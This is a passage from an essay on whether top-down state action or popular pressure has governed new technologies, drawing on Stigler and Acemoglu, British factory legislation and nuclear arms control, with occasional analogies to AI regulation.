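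His evidence was weaker than his conclusion required. He studied the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take business from the railways. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry only half as much as one that served a single station. Across the country, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railways specialised in long journeys that trucks couldn't yet match, and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. But a legislator who cared only about the public would also have let heavier trucks onto better roads, so the results are consistent with motives other than the railways' profits.

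Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate it with him. An essay in ProMarket, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, says that he overclaimed. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished much of its regulation of trucking and airlines, although his theory implies that the established companies should have been able to keep it. In the 1970s, it also adopted many consumer and environmental rules that his theory doesn't easily explain. The essay still credits him with seeing how much influence business has, and notes that Congress has passed very little environmental legislation since then.

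Sam Peltzman, another economist, has defended a milder version, in which a rule can protect the public and still favour large companies because they can afford to comply. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the bank rules that Congress passed in 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many small ones to leave the business. An expensive safety test for frontier models might likewise improve safety and lead small developers to leave. US licensing of AI chip exports may also serve particular companies as well as its official purpose. Peltzman's version seems much more plausible than Stigler's, but unlike Stigler's, it doesn't settle whether to regulate, since we would have to weigh the extra safety against the lost competition.

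Some people conclude from this that governments should regulate less, because nobody bothers to capture an agency that has nothing to give. Stigler instead closed by saying that it was useless to preach to the commissioners who regulated the railways, and that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the railways. That seems to call for popular pressure, but if voters have as little reason to follow regulation as he argued, most of them will stop paying attention soon after the campaign ends.

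Workers' groups also use the state this way. Stigler mentions building unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials, and occupations whose licensing laws made it a crime for outsiders to compete. Suppose the nurses' union forces the ministry to require that a nurse check every ranking the system makes. The rule might protect patients, or it might protect nurses' jobs at the patients' expense, and an outsider would have trouble telling which. The danger Stigler describes can come from any well-organised group that can pass its costs on to others, and a successful movement may become such a group.

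### Who chooses a technology's direction

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give popular pressure its strongest support. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that a technology can develop in more than one direction. A hospital, for example, can use AI to replace nurses or to help them notice what they would have missed. The people who control the technology choose the uses that benefit them, and they are good at persuading everyone else that their choice is progress. The book calls them a "vision oligarchy", according to The Irish Times (2023). Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that machines which raise output will raise wages too. They argue that ordinary people share in the gains when there is countervailing power, meaning organised groups, such as unions, that are strong enough to make those who control a technology share its gains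 or limit its harms.

Most of their evidence is historical. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Power and Progress*, they hold that labourers' incomes didn't rise during the first century of the Industrial Revolution, and that strong unions, regulation and relatively enlightened managers spread the gains from automation after the Second World War. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, describes their account of how journalists and organised labour in the late nineteenth-century United States drove a political movement against the great industrial fortunes, and how reforms of competition law and campaign finance followed. Since the 1970s, in their view, weaker unions have left companies freer to use computers to replace and monitor workers.

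Reviewers have criticized this history on several grounds, and its explanation of rising wages looks weakest. City Journal reports that the book gives unions, which grew in the late nineteenth century, much of the credit for wage growth after 1840. Unions could have sustained that growth, but they can't have started it decades before they had many members. Seabright (2024) finds the book inconsistent because it insists that technological change never raises wages by itself, then says forty pages later that workers did well in the 1950s and 1960s because new technologies created as many opportunities as they removed. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that unions helped shape those technologies, but they would then need to show how. Seabright also thinks the book caricatures the history of digital innovation.

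An economic historian's review of *Power and Progress* for the Cato Institute objects to the book's picture of the early factories. It argues that people also worked long hours in fields and workshops, and that every organisation, including the Royal Navy of the time, watches its members. Open Letters Review's piece on the book finds no sign that governments steered technology towards workers during the Industrial Revolution, and says that progress came when governments stopped granting privileges to elites. Another Cato Institute review criticises the book for treating persuasion as much like force.

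The Cato Institute campaigns for free markets and would probably dislike the book's remedies whatever the history showed, but some doubts come from elsewhere. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, remained unconvinced that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. The left-leaning think tank CEPR accepts the book's account of how English landlords enclosed common land to gain control over it, but wants its critique to go further, because the rich also depend on political power for their share of the gains. British factory laws test countervailing power more closely than a century of wages does, because one can trace who demanded each law and who enforced it.

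Even if Acemoglu and Johnson are right about the past, their remedies depend on governments. By their calculation, a US company pays about a fifth as much tax when it buys equipment or software to automate a task as when it hires people to do it. They propose reducing that advantage, taxing digital advertising and denying patents to surveillance technologies, none of which a union can do by itself. *Silicon Sovereigns* finds their call to action vague in places and notes that they never discuss public ownership. The essay also doubts that people who use AI can put much pressure on the companies. Users have an interest in restraining the companies but hardly any leverage over them, and the companies have little interest in restraining themselves. Workers are better placed, because they can withdraw their labour. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to stop studios from replacing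 them with AI, though the essay treats such bargaining power as rare in the United States.

### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu's earlier book with the political scientist James Robinson, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), gives the state a larger role. Acemoglu and Robinson compare the power of the state with the power of society to organise and resist it. If the state is much stronger, the result is despotism. If society is much stronger, there may be no effective government, and people live with feuds or restrictive customs that nobody has the authority to change. A country stays in the corridor between these outcomes only while both state and society keep gaining strength. The book calls this race the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

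Applied to AI, the idea supports neither state capacity nor popular pressure alone. If a ministry learns to monitor every large computer in the country and nobody outside can challenge it, it has moved towards despotism. A movement that wins a ban still needs the state to enforce it, as the dockworkers did. Nor does the idea support leaving AI to the market, because a weak state can't protect people from whoever is strongest.

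The book is hard to turn into more exact advice because it explains how whole countries developed over centuries, and often one can tell only afterwards whether a country was inside the corridor. It also doesn't say how quickly a public can organise to match a government that is acquiring new powers, which could matter a great deal if AI develops fast. But it does suggest a danger in building the state's capacity first and involving the public later, because a government that is already more powerful than its society has little reason to let society catch up.

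## Factory legislation in industrial Britain, 1802–1850

Between 1802 and 1850 the British Parliament passed the Factory Acts, which limited how long children and later women could work in textile mills. The first Act did almost nothing, but by 1850 inspectors had the right to enter any textile mill, and the law limited women and teenagers there to about ten and a half hours' work a day. Historians can trace who asked for each Act, who drafted it and who made mill owners obey it, so the case is a good test of what officials and organised workers each contributed.

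### Two laws that hardly anyone enforced

In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton mill near Manchester owned by Sir Robert Peel, father of the future prime minister. Local doctors began to worry about the health of mill children, and in 1802 Peel brought a bill before Parliament. The resulting Act limited apprentices (children legally bound to a mill) to twelve hours' work a day and banned them from working at night. It did not cover children who worked in the mills without an apprenticeship. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two visitors to inspect the mills, one of them a clergyman, but few made much effort to do so.

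Peel tried again in 1815, with a draft by the mill owner and social reformer Robert Owen. Parliament weakened it considerably before passing it in 1819. The new Act covered all children in cotton mills. It banned work under the age of nine and limited those up to sixteen to twelve hours a day. But a magistrate could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law, and the most likely witnesses depended on the mill for their wages. There had been two prosecutions by 1825.

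Both Acts were reforms from above, led by a mill owner and his allies with little popular pressure. The state also had no inspectors of its own to send into the mills, so it's hard to say whether the Acts failed for lack of pressure or lack of capacity.

### The Luddites

The government had far more capacity when workers attacked machines. From 1811 textile workers in Nottingham, and then in Lancashire and Yorkshire, broke machinery they blamed for low pay, bad conditions and poor-quality goods. They called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act, which made it a capital crime to destroy the frames used to make stockings and lace. That spring Luddites burned a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Another crowd attacked a steam-powered weaving mill at Middleton, where the defenders opened fire and killed several people. Troops,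 hangings and transportation to penal colonies had ended the movement by about 1816.

Weavers rioted again in Lancashire in April 1826, this time against power looms. Some manufacturers responded by trying to set a minimum wage for weavers, but they couldn't persuade the government to enforce it, and without state enforcement the weavers got no lasting rule.

### Wages during the "Engels' pause"

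Workers had some reason to think they were gaining little from the new machines. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, profits' share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

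In his explanation, new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and capitalists saved and invested much of those profits. By about 1850 investment had caught up with what the technology required, and wages then rose along with productivity. Unlike the explanation in *Power and Progress*, his doesn't depend on unions or laws.

Other economic historians dispute the numbers. Crafts (2020) wrote *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* in response to economists who treat the period as a warning about AI. He calculates that Allen's method should have given a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%. He also reports two higher estimates of the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840, 35% and 46.5%, but sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them.

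Crafts's main objection concerns labour's share of national income. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought shows what they could afford, but calculating their share of national income requires the prices of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Allen didn't have those prices and used the cost of living for both calculations. With newer data, Crafts finds that labour's share was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, and that profits grew mainly at the expense of land rents. It seems fairly safe to say that living standards rose slowly and lagged behind output for part of the period, but much less safe to say that employers took a growing share from their workers. None of these series measures the length of the working day, which became the workers' main complaint.

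### The Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest in this period happened in the countryside. It began in Kent in August 1830, when farm labourers started destroying threshing machines and burning farm property, often in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines through farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, and compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one.

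That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or parishes with machines may have differed in some other way. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Those parishes also had fewer riots after 1830, although they had been no calmer before. By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis.

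The higher figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. But the advertisements miss most of the machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine appear in them, so each recorded machine probably represents several real ones. The evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect. Caprettini and Voth also found that the link was about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter income could look for other work, but they treat this result as only suggestive.

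The government again sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. But the riots may have affected national politics through people who took no part in them. In March 1831 a bill to reform parliamentary elections passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The Whigs had proposed the bill, and most Tories opposed it. The Whigs called a general election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

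Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. After controlling for earlier election results and for differences in local economies and voting rules, they found that each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of a constituency's seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. The labourers could not vote, so any effect came through neighbours who could. Two checks support the result. The riots did not predict how constituencies had voted in the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference.

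The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and this estimate implies that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. By Aidt and Franck's own figures, that is about two-fifths of the increase, though they describe it as about half. Their other methods, including one based on travel time from the village where the riots began, gave effects two to five times as large. Saiegh argues in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* that the larger estimates arise from ignoring how the effect varied between places and with the number of riots. He concludes that the evidence doesn't show that the riots were instrumental in passing reform or that fear of revolution influenced the voters.

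A later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), examined how individual members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. It found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. It also found that violence in towns had some influence, but found no effect from violence in the countryside. So although the riots may have won some seats in the election, they were probably not the main reason for reform.

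The Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6% and gave seats to industrial towns such as Leeds. The new urban voters had to occupy property worth at least £10 a year, so mill owners could vote but most of their workers could not.

### The Ten Hours campaign and the 1833 Act

The campaign for shorter hours started while the Swing riots were spreading. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory from Yorkshire, published a letter in the *Leeds Mercury* claiming that child workers in Bradford were worse off than slaves on sugar plantations. Millworkers and sympathisers in Yorkshire and Lancashire organised Short Time Committees to demand a ten-hour day for everyone under eighteen. Many adult workers hoped this would shorten their own day too, because a mill would be hard to keep running after the children had gone home.

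Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, introduced the campaigners' bill in 1832. The Commons sent it to a committee, which Sadler chaired, and he called witnesses who described exhausted and beaten children. When newspapers printed extracts from the testimony in January 1833, many readers were appalled. By then Sadler had lost the election at Leeds, where one of the winners was a leading mill owner's son. The campaigners then recruited Lord Ashley, an evangelical Tory who later became Earl of Shaftesbury.

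Opponents complained that Sadler's committee had heard only one side and hadn't put its witnesses under oath. The government appointed a royal commission to investigate again. The campaigners saw this as a delaying tactic and tried to organise a boycott of it, while the commissioners dined with leading manufacturers. The commission reported that beatings were much rarer than Sadler had claimed. But it also concluded that long hours permanently damaged children's health and left them too tired to learn, and that this justified government intervention.

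The commission proposed an eight-hour day for children under thirteen, a shorter day than the campaigners had asked for, but nothing for adults. Mills could still run for sixteen hours by employing the children in two shifts. Ashley lost a crucial vote on the age limit, and the government passed an Act based on the commission's report. It limited children aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week and those aged thirteen to seventeen to twelve hours a day, and it banned night work for both groups. The Act also provided for four factory inspectors, who could enter mills, make detailed rules and act as magistrates.

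Both sides of the argument about who governs a new technology can cite these inspectors. Supporters of direction from above can point out that the campaigners disliked the Act that created the inspectorate, and that earlier laws without inspectors had failed. Those who emphasise popular pressure can reply that the government would probably not have appointed a commission in 1833 without the outcry over Sadler's evidence and a ten-hour bill already before Parliament.

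### What the inspectors changed

Four inspectors could not watch about 4,000 mills. They had to rely on local magistrates to try cases, but some magistrates owned mills themselves, and one inspector reported that a mill owner had tried a case against his own sons. Magistrates also reduced fines so much that breaking the law could cost less than obeying it.

At first the inspectors didn't side with the campaigners. In their first report, in 1835, they said they had found no deformity or injury to health from a twelve-hour day, and three of the four wanted to let children work those hours from the age of twelve. A government bill to permit this passed an early vote in 1836 by only 178 to 176, after Ashley attacked it as a step towards abolishing all protection, and ministers dropped it. That year, opposition in Parliament, backed by the Short Time Committees' meetings and petitions, preserved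 a rule that most of the inspectors had wanted to relax.

Within a few years the inspectors' evidence was helping the reformers. In 1838 Ashley used their reports on biased magistrates and useless schooling to accuse the government of deliberately ignoring violations. The inspectors were the most important witnesses before a parliamentary committee in 1840, and two of them joined a new royal commission on child labour. The Factory Act of 1844 dealt with several of their complaints. It barred mill owners and their close relatives from judging factory cases, required surgeons to verify children's ages, and gave the inspectors' assistants the right to enter mills. It also extended the twelve-hour limit to women. The 1802 Act could not have produced such evidence, because nobody had the job of recording how it failed.

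Popular pressure also stopped regulation. An 1843 government bill would have shortened children's working hours and created factory schools effectively controlled by the Church of England. Protestants outside that church organised more than 13,000 petitions with about two million signatures, and the government withdrew first the school clauses and then the whole bill.

### The Ten Hours Act and its repair

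In the debates on the 1844 Act, the Commons rejected a twelve-hour day for women and young people by three votes and then a ten-hour day by seven. Five members voted against both. The younger Peel, by then prime minister, opposed the ten-hour limit. When his ministers made clear they would resign over the issue, Ashley's amendment lost by 295 to 198.

After Peel's government fell, the Whigs returned to office with a cabinet divided over the ten-hour day. Without a government opposing it, the Ten Hours Act passed in 1847. From May 1848 it limited women and people under eighteen in most textile mills to 58 hours a week.

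The law limited each person's hours but still let a mill run from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night. Some mill owners got round the limit by splitting the working day into separate stints and moving people in and out. An inspector could tell from the lit windows that a mill was open, but he couldn't easily tell how long any one woman had been working inside. Inspectors and magistrates disagreed about whether the practice was legal, and in 1850 a court decided that the law's wording was too weak to prevent it.

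The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, offered a compromise. Women and young people could work only between six and six, or between seven and seven in winter, with an hour and a half for meals, and would stop at two o'clock on Saturdays. This made compliance much easier to check, but it lengthened the week to 60 hours. Ashley accepted because he feared losing a vote on a true ten-hour day. The Short Time Committees also accepted, partly because they needed to keep their main ally in Parliament. Parliament fixed similar hours for children in 1853.

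| Stage | Children's hours, 1833 Act | Ten-hour day, 1847 and 1850 Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Oastler, Sadler and the Short Time Committees | The same campaign, with Ashley in Parliament |
| Decision | Whig government, facing the campaigners' rival bill | Members of Parliament, once the government stopped opposing it |
| Content | Royal commission | Campaigners in 1847; Grey in 1850 |
| Enforcement | Four inspectors, often let down by magistrates | Inspectors with more help and a rule they could check |
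| Time from the start of the campaign in 1830 | 3 years to the Act, 14 to the stronger powers of 1844 | 17 years to the Act, 20 to a rule inspectors could enforce |

### Workers, Tory reformers and large mill owners

Some large mill owners wanted regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors. John Cam Hobhouse, who introduced a factory bill in 1831, told the Commons that leading manufacturers supported it because they couldn't compete with small mills that worked through the night. Stigler would have expected this motive, and it may well explain that year's ban on night work, but it doesn't explain much of what followed. Hobhouse had exaggerated his support, and opposition forced him to limit the bill to cotton. Mill owners resented the 1833 Act, and some campaigned for its repeal. A ten-hour day would also have shortened large owners' own production time, though a few, such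 as the cotton manufacturer John Fielden, supported it out of conviction.

The Tory and evangelical reformers have a better claim. Few millworkers could vote, so they needed someone to introduce their bills, and Ashley turned down a place in Peel's government in 1841 to stay free to do so. Many of the reformers were sincerely religious, and the landowners among them could vote for shorter factory hours at little cost to themselves. A reformer with government support could move quickly. Ashley obtained a royal commission on child labour in 1840, and two years later both front benches welcomed his Act banning women and children from working underground in mines.

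Ashley had no such support on factory hours, and there the workers' organisation seems to have made the difference. Peel disagreed with Ashley on the issue and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the campaign's influence, yet he told the Commons in 1838 that it should settle the matter, because otherwise "the excitement of the manufacturing districts would continue to be kept up". The workers also had leverage because mill owners depended on their labour, and people might not have that leverage over the owners of advanced AI. Still, the campaign didn't control the timing. The ten-hour limit failed in 1844 and passed in 1847 mainly because one government had opposed it and the next had no agreed position.

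The Luddites had been at least as determined as the Ten Hours campaigners, but the government sent soldiers against them. The campaigners avoided that partly by petitioning instead of breaking machines. They also had an easier case to make, because Members of Parliament could pity an exhausted child without giving up the principle that employers and adult men should settle wages and hours between themselves.

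The Ten Hours movement had largely faded by 1850, and mill owners soon took advantage by forming a national association in 1855 to resist further regulation. In 1856, after a court ruled that they had to fence off all dangerous shafts and gearing, they obtained an Act, over the inspectors' objections, that limited the duty to the parts women and children were likely to touch. But from 1860 Parliament extended factory regulation to bleaching, lace, pottery and match-making without a similar movement to demand it, largely because the textile industry had continued to prosper despite predictions that the law would ruin it.

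## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan, the test ban and the freeze campaign

Limits on nuclear weapons depended on agreement between hostile governments as well as on what officials and campaigners did at home. No government could send inspectors into another country's bomb factories the way Parliament could send them into any textile mill in Britain. Experts designed the Baruch Plan of 1946 with little organised public support. The test ban of 1963 and the missile treaty of 1987 followed years of mass protest, though it's less clear how much the protest contributed to them.

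### An international owner for atomic energy

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but many of the scientists who had built them expected the Soviet Union to catch up within a few years. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power authority, to study international control of atomic energy. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the report published in March.

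The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Power stations and bombs can use the same uranium and much of the same machinery, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owners intended. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all the uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. A government caught running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could turn into bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this belief was wrong.

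President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan considerably. He left mining and refining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. In June he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. His plan kept the veto and left each country to punish violators under its own laws.

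The two sides argued most about the veto, although it was probably a minor issue compared with the others. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, which a veto couldn't prevent. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States went on making bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were its secrecy about its uranium and its secrecy about its scientific progress, and that the United States wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to proceed itself. Even if the two sides had agreed on the order, inspection would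 have raised a similar problem, because a search thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

Ten members of the commission voted for the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", because several causes might each have been enough. Stalin wanted his own bomb and no foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years and give them diplomatic leverage. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and secrecy rules had limited what scientists who disagreed could say. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required something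 like Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough military balance between the two powers.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, popular pressure pushed Truman to commit himself in principle to international control in late 1945. But the public had no settled view of what that meant. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. A month later, only 17% favoured control through the Security Council. The atomic scientists formed energetic campaign groups, but then had to spend much of their time on a separate dispute over whether the military or civilians would run atomic energy at home. No large movement was ready to punish Truman politically for letting the plan fail.

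The Baruch Plan is an awkward case for people who believe in top-down direction. The US government owned the technology, employed many of the leading experts and had a detailed plan, but it had no authority over other countries. Governments that want to control AI start with less, since companies do most of the development. Zaidi and Dafoe add that knowledge of AI is widely spread and that outsiders can verify nuclear activity more easily than AI development. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less starkly opposed interests than in 1946. They also warn that the failed negotiation is only one case.

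Campaigners and commentators still draw lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes it to show that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The first big treaty to limit nuclear weapons was partial, which supports that suggestion.

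### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had forecast. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. Women in Japan started a petition against nuclear weapons. Eventually 32 million people signed it, according to the editor's introduction to Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004).

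Fallout from nuclear tests was already getting into milk and children's teeth, while nuclear war was still a future danger. Campaigners could therefore point to a present harm and make a simple demand for an end to testing. Americans founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in Britain the following year. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists.

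The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests that March, just after finishing a series. The United States and Britain stopped in the autumn, after finishing theirs. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that protest had left President Eisenhower little choice. In Waging Nonviolence (2017) he says the administration had never planned to stop testing, because it thought national security depended on improving its weapons. He quotes Eisenhower's exasperated remark that testing was "not evil", but people had come to believe it was. Eisenhower plainly disagreed with the protesters, so the remark is good evidence that he was giving way to their opinion.

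But the halt was only a promise, and the Soviet government resumed testing in September 1961. Soviet citizens were not free to organise against the decision. The United States restarted underground tests the same month. In November, according to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting, President Kennedy doubted that the country could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons", presumably meaning above ground. He said so in private, so the worry was probably real. But the following July the United States set off several small devices at or near the surface in Nevada. Domestic opposition had made the tests politically harder for Kennedy but had not prevented them.

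Meanwhile, negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric test thousands of miles away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on seismic instruments. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Protesters in Trafalgar Square could demand an end to testing, but they could not help negotiators judge whether three visits would be enough.

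A ban that left out underground tests avoided the problem. The United States and Britain offered one in August 1962. The Soviet Union refused, but accepted much the same terms less than a year later. Western campaigners had been pressing for a ban throughout, so their pressure doesn't easily explain the change. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis had brought both superpowers close to nuclear war, and over the next few months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, quarrelled more openly with China, which was building its own bomb. A ban on atmospheric tests also suited countries that already had advanced weapons and knew how to test them underground.

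Negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about ten days in July 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and relied on each side's own detection equipment. Campaigners had both demanded the treaty and helped to arrange it. Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to use a meeting with Khrushchev to prepare the way for an agreement. Wittner reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the main credit for the treaty to SANE and Women Strike for Peace, and that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, credited world opinion.

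Those officials were in a position to know, but they can't both be right about why the treaty came in 1963 if the same public opinion had failed to produce it in 1962. Popular pressure explains why Western governments wanted a ban better than it explains the timing. It also fits the treaty's exemption of underground tests, which released little of the fallout that had alarmed people, though the limits of detection would have led officials to the same terms. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Wittner acknowledges in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, published in Peace Magazine, that the treaty helped persuade many activists that the danger had passed, and their organisations shrank.

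### The freeze campaign

Popular concern revived in the late 1970s, as relations between the superpowers worsened. American peace groups were already asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. She proposed a mutual freeze on testing, production and deployment. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the organisers kept the campaign respectable, even putting its headquarters in St. Louis instead of on the East Coast.

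President Reagan's government helped the freeze campaign by being slow to propose any arms control of its own. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that freeze supporters tried to fill the gap. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced a rival resolution for a freeze only at equal and much lower levels, which let politicians support "a freeze" without asking Reagan to stop building any weapons.

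On 12 June 1982 the freeze campaign held a rally in New York, then the largest political rally in American history. Wittner puts attendance at nearly a million, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts it at about three-quarters of a million. That autumn the freeze won in every state that voted on it except Arizona, nine out of ten, and in 34 of the 37 cities and counties. The campaign group Nukewatch puts the total at 10.7 million votes in favour out of about 18 million.

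Those votes required no sacrifice from anyone. New Jersey's question passed with 66%, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, but it was advisory and only required state officials to send the result to Washington. Whether a vote is binding also matters for the 2026 data-centre ballot measures. The freeze did not draw unusually many voters either. Ranney (1983) found that turnout averaged 37.6% on the freeze questions, compared with 40.2% on all referendums that year. Polls in 1983 put support for the freeze at about 72%, but Reagan easily won re-election a year later against a party whose platform included it, so the issue seems to have been much less salient than it was popular.

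The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 on 4 May 1983, after its opponents had added many exceptions. Voteview's summary in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* notes that the United States could keep modernising and deploying weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement, and that even under a freeze both countries could replace old weapons one for one. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* adds that Reagan's supporters secured a late change under which any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. The Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983) reported that Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but still couldn't support it. The Senate defeated a similar resolution.

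Officials nevertheless took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group, with members from the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that sent officials around the country to speak against it. Reagan's administration had talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war, but in April 1982 he began saying that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, with protests growing in Europe, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan may have disliked the weapons long before the protests, but the timing suggests that the protests gave him a reason to say so.

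### The missile treaty of 1987

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles grew out of an offer Reagan made in November 1981, when huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against NATO's plan to put new American missiles there. He offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Stan Riveles, a former US arms control negotiator, said at an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* that the administration expected a refusal and made the offer to win public support for deployment. The first missiles arrived in late 1983.

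Then the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to the American offer. Some leading Western politicians were horrified, but the US government couldn't easily reject its own proposal. Wittner quotes Reagan's arms control director as saying, "We had to take yes for an answer". The treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in all, and let each side inspect the other's sites for 13 years.

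Wittner says Gorbachev was a convert to the disarmament movement. He met its leaders often, and on their advice he stopped making a missile agreement conditional on settling the dispute over Reagan's planned missile defences. Someone who explains treaties by state interests would stress instead that the Soviet economy couldn't bear the arms race and that the new American missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes. On that account, the missiles' deployment, which protesters had failed to stop, gave Gorbachev a reason to negotiate their removal.

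Both accounts could be partly true, but the dates suggest that Gorbachev deserves a large share of the credit. Protest peaked in 1983, the year the Soviet Union walked out of the talks, and the American campaign was declining by 1987. Wittner himself calls the previous Soviet leadership a stumbling block, which implies that pressure in the West wasn't enough.

### How much did protest restrain governments?

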